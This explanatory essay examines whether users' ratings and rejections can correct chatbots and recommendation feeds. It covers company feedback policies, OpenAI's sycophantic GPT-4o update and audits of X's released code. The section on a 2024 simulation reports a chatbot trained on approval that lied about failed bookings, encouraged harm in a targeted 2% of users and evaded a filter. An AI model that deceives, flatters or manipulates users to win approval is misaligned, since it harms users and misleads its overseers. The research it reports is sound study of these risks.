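Claude's memory is a set of short files, one per topic, that users can edit or delete. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, published in August 2026, gives the example of a company that changes its name. The user corrects one file, and later conversations use the new name. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, so someone with a gluten allergy has to turn on storage for such subjects or mention the allergy each time they want a recipe.

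These are the companies' own descriptions, and neither includes a measurement of how reliably an edit changes later answers.

### Where a thumbs-down goes

The thumbs-down button mainly sends information to the company. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, rating an answer allows OpenAI to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company stores rated conversations for up to five years and may train on them. By default, Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' chats unless someone rates them, and the owner of a business account can switch the rating buttons off. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, Google keeps rated Gemini conversations for up to three years, and trained staff review them. Users can add a reason,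 such as "Offensive / Unsafe".

Rejecting an answer therefore means giving up some privacy. Someone who opted out of training because they discuss their health with ChatGPT may decide that a bad answer isn't worth reporting.

A thumbs-down may not change the answers that the user gets later. Anthropic separates each rating from the user's identity and doesn't combine it with their other conversations, so Claude can't learn from a thumbs-down that a particular user is vegan. In April 2025 OpenAI said it was building a way for users to directly influence their interactions with real-time feedback, but its current memory page doesn't list the thumbs-down among the controls.

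The table shows what the three companies describe on these pages.

| What the user does | This conversation | Stored memory | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses thumbs-down | No effect described | No effect described | OpenAI and Anthropic may train on the conversation; Google may use it to improve its services |
| Regenerates an answer (Gemini) | Produces another version | No effect described | No effect described |
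| Complains in the chat | The model can use the complaint in its next answer | ChatGPT and Claude may store it | Possible for ChatGPT and Claude, if the user allows training |
| Edits the memory (ChatGPT, Claude) | Not specified | Changes what is stored | Possible for ChatGPT, if the user allows training |

A chatbot's statement that it will learn from a complaint is weak evidence that it will. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it was trained.

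### Few ratings, many complaints

Like people on feeds, chatbot users seldom press the rating buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant at Google, for nine weeks and about 36,000 turns of conversation. The thumbs buttons produced far less data than the tone of users' messages, which was more often negative than positive.

Complaints in the chat itself are common. Liu, Zhang and Choi read 34 randomly chosen conversations from WildChat, a collection of everyday chats with GPT models, and found feedback on the first answer in 30 of the 34 second messages, most of it negative. The share is so high partly because all of these users wrote a second message, and partly because the researchers counted rephrasing a question or asking for a missing detail as negative feedback. A company would need software to find such messages at scale, but GPT-4o-mini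 found only 36% of the feedback in the conversations that the researchers had labelled by hand.

Praise was rarer and could be misleading. Some people praised a chatbot for going along with an improper request, and in many of the praised LMSYS chats, users were trying to get past the chatbot's safety rules. Training on this praise would reward the model for breaking those rules.

Liu and colleagues at New York University also tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had a stronger model rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, once using the complaint and once from scratch. A scoring model that couldn't see the complaints preferred the complaint-based version only 19% of the time. Training on the rewritten answers helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones. The researchers concluded that complaints reveal a lot about users but are a noisy signal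 for training.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the scoring is mainly at fault. They planted errors in good answers, for example by changing a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked two models to improve the answers, with and without feedback about the error, and repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints.

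| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then selected the cases where only the version written with feedback fixed the problem, and asked a strong model which version was better. For real complaints, it chose the corrected answer in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. An automatic judge can therefore miss the improvement the user asked for.

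The results for planted errors are more reliable, because the researchers knew what was wrong and their automatic check for a fix agreed well with human reviewers. On real complaints, the check agreed with reviewers only weakly (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It also tested only whether the new answer addressed the complaint, which could itself be mistaken.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues had first removed complaints that shouldn't apply to everyone, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, which left only 48% of the real complaints. The removed complaints would be more useful in the user's own memory than in a model for everyone. A thumbs-down without a comment gives a company much less information for telling the two kinds apart.

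### A simulation of training on approval

Both studies used complaints to repair particular answers. A company can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to maximize approval. The model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely. Language models also played the users and rated the answers, and in most settings these were Llama-3-8B-Instruct too. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

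In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot reported it. Users had good reason to be unhappy, but training on their ratings taught the chatbot to hide the failure, often by telling them that the booking had gone through.

In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and approved when it encouraged them. Most people wouldn't respond this way, so the researchers made only 2% of users do so, while the others approved of sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% and to advise everyone else properly. It could tell the two groups apart by background details in their conversations, even when those details did not describe the 2% as gullible.

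Training leads a model to single out such a small group because doing so raises average approval. Suppose 98% of users approve only of warnings about drugs and 2% approve only of encouragement to use them. A model that warns everyone gets 98% approval, while one that warns the majority and encourages the rest gets 100%, so reinforcement learning favours the second. A company that looks only at average approval would see a small improvement.

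The countermeasures helped only in part. Adding standard safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), so the model looked safer than it was. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced the harm. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and began to talk users out of booking, which is harder for a filter to catch. For example, it mentioned bad weather at their destination.

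Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, all old and small by today's standards. A bigger limitation is that they designed the simulated users to reward harm, so their experiments show what training can do with such approval, but not how often real people give it. They didn't test real users, partly for ethical reasons, so the later evidence from real products is especially useful.

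### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months after that paper appeared, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI published two accounts of the sycophantic GPT‑4o update. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal,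 which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it had probably made the shift worse.

OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account reports a test of the same update without the thumbs data. The ratings were probably one cause, but we can't tell how much they contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Those who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI's automatic tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

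The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night as a quick remedy and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Earlier feedback had helped to hide the flattery, but perhaps more people noticed it once the model was available to everyone. OpenAI doesn't say whether the later feedback came from thumbs-down presses or from complaints elsewhere, so the episode isn't clear evidence that the button alerted OpenAI to the problem.

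Afterwards, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and add tests for sycophancy before each release. It also promised to take hands-on testing more seriously, let volunteers try some models early, and block releases over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. It didn't say it would stop training on ratings. It still described a thumbs-down as a useful sign that something had gone wrong, and according to its help page, it may still train on rated conversations.

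### Why Meta kept ratings out of the reward

Meta reached a similar view of ratings while developing the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model. The team trained smaller models to predict how users would react to an answer, including whether they would give it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or write a comment about it.

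The predictions of thumbs-up had several biases. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictions favoured flattery. People also tended to skip the rating when a character asked a clarifying question and rate the final answer instead, so a model trained to win thumbs-ups would learn to give long answers when it should have asked what the user meant. A rating could also reflect the user's mood from earlier in the conversation rather than the quality of the latest answer.

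Nie and colleagues used two of these predictions, for a thumbs-up and for the user continuing the chat, to help choose good training examples. They dropped the predictions of thumbs-down and written comments. They did not use any of the predictions as a direct reward. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared pairs of answers.

That reward could also fail. For the twelfth version, Meta's model of the annotators' preferences rated the new answers to user messages higher in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual range, but a measure of engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats an unusually high score as a warning. Paying people to judge answers avoids some of the biases in thumbs data, but a model can still learn to score higher without giving better answers.

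### Bad answers that people like

For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used a model to classify more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, looked for conversations that could give someone false beliefs, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their own values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that others are persecuting them, or write every message they send to a partner. In a separate sample of ordinary conversations, severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

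People gave these risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The ratings also varied with whether users recognised the harm. Approval was above average when a conversation showed that someone had adopted a false belief, but well below average when it showed that someone had acted against their own values, probably because many of these users expressed regret. Some wrote that "it wasn't me" after sending messages that Claude had drafted.

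A thumbs-down can flag a bad answer that the user recognises as bad, but not one that the user likes. This is a bigger problem for chatbots than for a feed that shows too many cooking videos, because a chatbot's answer can convince the user that it is right.

The comparison is limited because a rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The results show that real users sometimes approve of the kind of answer that the 2024 simulation rewarded, but they don't show that Claude targets vulnerable people, as the model in that simulation did.

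Training on approval alone would probably encourage such answers, but companies combine it with other signals. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. For each of 360 risky prompts, they used it to select the best of up to 32 answers. The selected answers were about as likely to be harmful in these ways as answers picked at random. The other signals seem to have offset the effect of approval without making such answers less likely.

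Asking people to rate an answer again a week later might identify the messages they regretted sending. It would help less with false beliefs, because most users who had acted on one still believed it.

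## What rejections cannot correct when the objective is hidden

TikTok may have kept showing Amy Russell ADHD videos because it misjudged what she wanted, or because showing them served its objective. Rejections can correct wrong predictions about what a user wants, but not the objective.

1. A press changes what the system predicts about the user who pressed. If it becomes training data, it can also change predictions about other users.
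2. The company chooses the objective, including the weights that turn predictions into a ranking score. A press doesn't change the weights.
3. Rejections can therefore repair a mistaken picture of the user. If the picture is accurate and the objective is at fault, they leave the fault in place.
4. The objective changes only if the company changes it. Users who can't see the objective can't tell whether it needs changing, or whether the company has already changed it.

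The second step describes how companies build these systems today, and they could build them differently. The fullest version of Pilot let people adjust weights themselves, and a company could write software that lowers the weight on replies whenever rejections rise. The company would still have to decide how large a rise should trigger a change and which weights to adjust.

The third step has a partial exception. On X, if a user rejects enough posts of one kind, those rejections may outweigh whatever the rest of the formula adds for such posts, but only in that user's own feed.

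The fourth step is the easiest to doubt, because people see hundreds of posts a day and might hope to work out the objective from them.

### Two rules behind one screen

Suppose a platform has three posts and shows each user the two with the highest scores. It might score them by a "likes" rule, which gives a post one point for each percentage point of predicted chance that the user will like it, or by an "anger" rule, which also adds one point for each percentage point of predicted chance of an angry reply. Under either rule, rejecting a post lowers its score by three points, and rejecting it again has no further effect.

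Ann has a 10% chance of liking a football clip and an 8% chance of liking a recipe, and she wouldn't reply angrily to either. The third post insults a politician, and she has a 1% chance of liking it and a 3% chance of replying angrily. The table gives the score for each button she could press on the two posts she sees.

| Ann rejects | Football clip (both rules) | Recipe (both rules) | Insult ("likes" rule) | Insult ("anger" rule) |
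|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| The football clip | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| The recipe | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both | 7 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

In every row, the two rules put the same posts on Ann's screen in the same order. The insult always comes third, so she never sees it. However she uses the button, she can't find out whether the platform adds points for making people angry.

Ben cares less than Ann about football and cooking, so he has a 3% chance of liking the clip and a 2% chance of liking the recipe. His chances for the insult are the same as Ann's. Under the "likes" rule, he sees the clip and the recipe. Under the "anger" rule, the insult comes first with four points. If he rejects it, it drops to one point and he sees the clip and the recipe instead. His feed then looks the same as it would under the "likes" rule, but the platform still adds points for angry replies. Another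 insult will also start with four points unless the system connects it with the one he rejected.

A real user sees far more than two posts, and each one rules out some possible objectives. But Ann would see only the posts' order, not their scores. If a furious post reached her, the cause could be the objective, the system's wrong guess that she likes politics, or a shortage of better posts that day.

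### Posts that no feedback can bring up

Ann might see the insult if she changed her behaviour enough, for instance by going back and disliking every recipe she had ever liked. For some items, even that wouldn't work. Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, call an item reachable for a user if some feedback that the user could give would make the system recommend it. They state this as a problem to solve for each user and item:

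find the allowed rating history r with the lowest cost, such that the system recommends item i to someone with history r

The difficulty of reaching an item is the distance between the new ratings and the user's existing or predicted ones. If no allowed history leads to the item, the user can't reach it. A user's recourse is the share of unseen items they can reach, and the system's availability is the share of all items that at least one user can reach.

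The way a system describes an item can prevent it from being recommended to anyone. Suppose a film service rates how frightening each film is, giving a comedy −2, a mild thriller 1 and a horror film 2. It also gives each user a single number for taste, and multiplies the two numbers to get a score. A user with a taste of 1 gets scores of −2, 1 and 2, so the horror film ranks first. A user with a taste of −1 gets 2, −1 and −2, so the comedy ranks first. The mild thriller always comes second, even for someone who wants exactly that. With more numbers per film, more films can come first for somebody. Dean and colleagues proved that when such a system recommends one film at a time, the films it can recommend are those at the corners of the smallest convex shape that encloses all the films.

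They tested the idea on a public collection of about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films. When the model described each film with 16 numbers, about 60% of the films were available to users who had rated fewer than 100. With 256 or 512 numbers, about 99% were. These are minimum figures, because the test can miss films that are available. The films that failed the test tended to have fewer ratings and lower average ratings. If the system never recommends a film, few people will rate it, which could keep it unavailable.

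A larger model doesn't always give users more control. To be sure of reaching every available film, a user may need to adjust as many ratings as the model uses numbers to describe each film. Dean and colleagues ran another test where they fixed the past ratings of 100 users and let them respond only to five new films, and the smaller models left more films within reach. Five random films also gave users slightly more reach than the five with the highest predicted ratings.

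That test is the closest to a feed, where people mostly respond to what appears. Someone who only rejects has even fewer options, since the users in the test could also give high ratings. But the test covered a single round of feedback, and a user who keeps responding might get further. The models were also much simpler than those behind today's large feeds, so the percentages don't apply to TikTok or X.

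### When people watch what they don't want

A company could publish an ideal-sounding objective, such as "maximise the benefit to users", and still misjudge what benefits them, because it has to estimate benefit from behaviour. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a host whose guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl while the guest is hoping that somebody will take it away. Refilling it would probably have been right if the bowl had contained salad.

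Their model splits a user into an impulsive self and a considered self. After each post, there is a chance q that the considered self still wants more. Until it has had enough, it gets an average value v from each post. Throughout the visit, each post also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. But there is also a chance p that a post hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next one whatever the considered self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". The expected number of posts viewed and the expected benefit to the considered self are

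posts viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − p × W ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the user wants five posts on average. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its posts more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Posts viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
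| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would do more harm than good, so the user stops coming. A platform that maximises viewing would stop just short of that point, at 15 posts and a benefit of zero. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the platform can vary only moreishness.

The platform could also have raised the number of posts viewed from five to nine by making the posts worth staying for. If p is 0 and q rises to 8/9, the user views nine posts, but the benefit is 18 instead of 6. A company that looks only at the length of visits can't tell these two cases apart. It faces much the same difficulty as Ann, since the behaviour it observes fits more than one explanation.

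A deliberate rejection can help here, because it probably comes from the considered self, but it removes only one kind of post. In the model, a feed that mixes several sources has the average moreishness of those sources. Suppose five topics each have a moreishness, p, of 0.8, and the user rejects betting videos. The other four topics still average 0.8, so a user who wanted five posts still views nine. The user objects to being hooked, but can't express that by rejecting a betting video.

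The model is theoretical, uses no data from real users, and counts only the wishes of the considered self. Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that everything appealing to impulse is harmful. If more moreish posts are also more valuable, the user's benefit can rise at first as posts become more moreish, then fall.

### When the system changes what people want

In the cases so far, the user's tastes stayed the same while the system tried to learn them. A system that maximises engagement over a long period can also increase it by changing those tastes, because some are easier to satisfy than others. For example, a platform may have more of one kind of post, or people with strong tastes may respond more predictably.

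*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies this in a simulation where users gradually adapt their preferences to what they expect the feed to offer. A list of numbers, u, represents a user's preferences at a given moment, and another, x, represents the item they choose. Engagement is u · x, which multiplies each entry in u by the matching entry in x and adds the results. One recommender uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole series of recommendations, and another maximises it one step at a time.

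The researchers then scored the items people chose against three sets of preferences: those people had when they chose, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations. They also trained another recommender to score well on the sum of all three.

| What the recommender maximised | By preferences at the time | By original preferences | By preferences after random recommendations |
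|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement over the whole series | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Engagement at each step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| The sum of all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first recommender looks best if users judge it by their preferences at the time. Judged by their original preferences, though, what they chose had slightly negative value. The recommender had moved them towards tastes that were easy to serve. The step-by-step recommender did this too, but less, so planning ahead isn't the only cause.

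The simulated users had no rejection buttons, but the result fairly clearly applies to such buttons too, because people reject items according to their current preferences. Someone whose tastes have moved towards the feed will find less to reject, so a fall in rejections could mean that the system has learned the user's tastes or that it has changed them. The chatbots that learned to win approval from susceptible users raise a similar problem, since the users who could have complained were satisfied.

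Carroll and colleagues designed their setting so that a system would benefit from changing people's preferences, and they say that this may not be true of real settings. The results show that the incentive can have this effect, but they don't show how often it does. It is also unclear which preferences should count, since people develop new interests and a system that held them to their original tastes would be a bad one. Random recommendations are a rough stand-in for how someone's tastes would have developed without the recommender.

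### Fewer presses without better posts

A company might try to bring rejections into its objective by telling its engineers to minimise them. The number it would be minimising depends on three things:

rejections = posts shown × share that are unwanted × chance that the user rejects an unwanted post

If 2% of 1,000 posts are unwanted and users reject 5% of those, the company records one rejection. Halving the share of unwanted posts would halve the count, and so would moving the reject button into a menu where half as many people press it. The second change is much easier, but it makes the feed worse because the system has fewer rejections to learn from.

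Among Mozilla's less active volunteers, an extra one-click button raised feedback from 23 to 50 pieces per thousand videos. Removing a button like that might cut recorded rejections by about half without any change in the recommendations. A company may have innocent reasons for moving a button, such as saving space on a small screen, but if managers judge the redesign by whether rejections fall, they will count hiding the button as a success.

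Something similar can happen without any change to the interface. X's formula takes points off a post according to the chance that the user will press a rejection button, not the chance that they'll dislike the post. If Ben stops pressing because nothing seems to change, a model trained on his behaviour would predict fewer rejections from him, and the formula would then take fewer points off the posts he dislikes.

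To avoid this, a company could ask a random sample of users whether they had wanted particular posts, including posts they hadn't rejected. The answers wouldn't depend on how easy the button is to find. But a survey measure can also go wrong as a target. Kleinberg and colleagues consider asking people how much of their time on a platform they regret, and point out that the easiest way to reduce regret to zero is for everyone to leave the platform.

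### Harm to people who have nothing to press

In January 2026, X faced criticism over explicit images Grok had generated of real people, including minors, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Opens The Black Box*. A woman in one of these images might not use X, or the image might never appear in her feed. If she does find it, blocking the account that posted it hides it only from her. The people who looked for the image have no reason to reject it.

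Reporting is a partial exception, because a viewer can report a post for someone else's sake and moderators can then remove it for everyone. But this relies on the post reaching people who object to it. A feed that predicts rejections well will show the post mainly to people who don't object, just as it shows rage bait to those who tolerate it. Better personalisation could therefore reduce reports without reducing the harm.

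After users and some governments complained, xAI, which operates Grok, stopped the chatbot from editing photos of real people. No rejection control could have done that, and a company that measured harm by counting its users' rejections would have missed the harm to the people in the photos.

### What a company can learn from the total

One could reply that companies do read their users' feedback. Many presses of a button may persuade somebody at the company to change a weight, even though no single press can change it. Facebook looked at who was hiding posts and changed how hides counted. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, partly because of user feedback. X has raised its penalty for "Not interested" several times since August, although it hasn't said whether rejections influenced those changes.

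A company could use even a small amount of deliberate feedback to judge whether to trust engagement at all. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether changes that increase engagement also increase satisfaction in surveys. If satisfaction tends to fall instead, the company should rely less on engagement. They also suggest asking people how long they had meant to stay. In the example above, the user wanted five posts and viewed nine, a difference of four. Since that difference equals p ÷ (1 − p), the company can work out that p is 0.8, which it couldn't do from the length of the visit alone.

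A company could even look for unwanted shifts in taste before it releases a new recommender. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on records of past recommendations and choices, then used it to predict how different recommenders would change people's preferences. The model overestimated the sum of the three scores for the recommender that had changed people most, predicting 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. It still correctly ranked that recommender well below the one trained on all three scores, for which it predicted 14.87 when the true figure was 16.05.

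All of this lets the company correct the objective, but it falls short of letting users correct it. The company may also be reluctant to do so. In the simulation, the recommender that respected people's earlier preferences got 30% less engagement than the one that maximised it. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but a company that depends on advertising might not. Cheng and colleagues argue that a change to a platform is unlikely to last if it reduces advert views too much. If they are right, rejections are most likely to change an objective when the change costs the company little money or when unhappy users are about to leave.

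### What outsiders can find without the code

Another reply is that people can find out what an objective does without seeing it. Ann couldn't tell the "likes" rule from the "anger" rule, but a researcher who compared her feed with Ben's could. A researcher with hundreds of accounts, each with a different history, could rule out many more possible objectives than any one user.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) list several studies of this kind, whose findings no individual user could have established by using feedback controls. Twitter's own researchers found that the algorithm boosted the mainstream right more than the left in six of the seven countries they studied. An audit with scripted accounts found that new users' default feeds leaned right during the 2024 US presidential election. A randomised experiment found that ranking by engagement amplified emotional posts hostile to the other political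 side.

Dean and colleagues note that an auditor can also measure reachability in a system whose workings are secret, by trying many histories and recording what the system recommends. Every item that appears is reachable, but an item that never appears might still be reachable through a history the auditor didn't try, so the test gives only a minimum for the number of reachable items.

For many purposes, this is enough. A regulator that wants TikTok to stop refilling people's feeds with betting videos can demand that result and test for it, as in the relapse experiments, without knowing the system's weights. It would have to keep testing, though, because the company can change those weights at any time. Tests of behaviour are also poor at finding causes. If new accounts get a feed that leans right, the reason could be which posts the system gathers, how it weighs replies, or whether paying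 users get a boost, and each would need a different remedy.

### What the code leaves out

Reading the code to find causes also has limits, and auditors rarely do it. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which had inspected source code, and that one concerned news apps.

An audit of the code that X released in September 2025 started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to whatever produced it, because reading all of the roughly 615,000 lines wasn't practical. The audit excluded old code that the current feed no longer uses. That code refers to 36 settings that are defined nowhere in the release, which an auditor could easily have mistaken for secrets.

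They sorted the parts of the system into four grades.

| Grade | What an outsider can see | Example from X's code |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its settings | Removing posts more than 48 hours old |
| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the settings in use | The weights on predicted reactions |
| Interface only | That the system calls on a service, and what it gets back | Grok's labels for spam or low quality |
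| Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" content chosen for extra distribution |

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where code still in use depends on something missing from X's release. These include the main ranking model and the 30 ranking weights, all of which the release sets to zero. With those values, every post would score zero, so the real weights must come from elsewhere. A reader of the code can see which reactions X predicts but not which of them it rewards, and so can't determine the objective.

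Reading the code revealed things that no test of the feed would have shown. In 2023, explicit rules multiplied the scores of paying "verified" authors by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 version no longer runs those rules, but its ranking model still receives an author's verified status as an input and may have learned to raise or lower posts because of it. The code also contains a Grok label for a post's political leaning, which, according to a comment beside it, is only for measurement and doesn't affect recommendations. Nothing in the release contradicts this, though services that X hasn't released could use the label.

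Bekavac and Mayer studied X's repository "the-algorithm". The fuller release of August 2026 is in a different one, "x-algorithm", which Pensler links to in *Auf GitHub*. X first published the rewritten system there in January 2026, and the two researchers left it out, so their findings don't show that 13 pieces are missing from X's current code.

The January version had drawn similar complaints. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that it lacked the transparency that would help people understand how X works. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, argued that it was less transparent than it looked. In his view, any bias is now in a trained model, which has learned from likes, replies and reposts that anger holds people's attention. Nobody has to write that bias into the code,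 so reading the code cannot reveal it.

The August release partly addressed this by including the weights. X also says that outside researchers trained and ran its Phoenix scoring system before the release, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). That is good evidence that the code works, but it doesn't show what X's own Phoenix has learned, because a separately trained copy can make different predictions and X has not released the live model's parameters.

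X also began testing a page called Under the Hood, which lets some users check whether X has labeled their account or posts in ways that could limit their reach. Kumari reports that it is open to a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old and have posted ten times in the past month. The page helps people who suspect that X is hiding their posts, but it doesn't show readers why a post came first.

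X's objective is therefore no longer fully hidden. Anyone can read that X gives a predicted reply far more weight than a predicted like. Someone who thinks this rewards quarrels can say so with evidence, and ETV Bharat reports that developers can propose changes to the code. X's engineers review the proposals, so the company still decides.

The EU's Digital Services Act may let researchers look further. It gives approved researchers access to data that large platforms don't publish, if they need it to study risks to society. Bekavac and Mayer note that the act neither mentions nor excludes source code. Researchers could use their list of missing pieces to decide what to request. For example, they could ask for the model's scores on matched posts with the author's verified status switched on and off, to learn whether paying for verification raises a post's rank. X would have to run that comparison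 on the live model or let the researchers do it.
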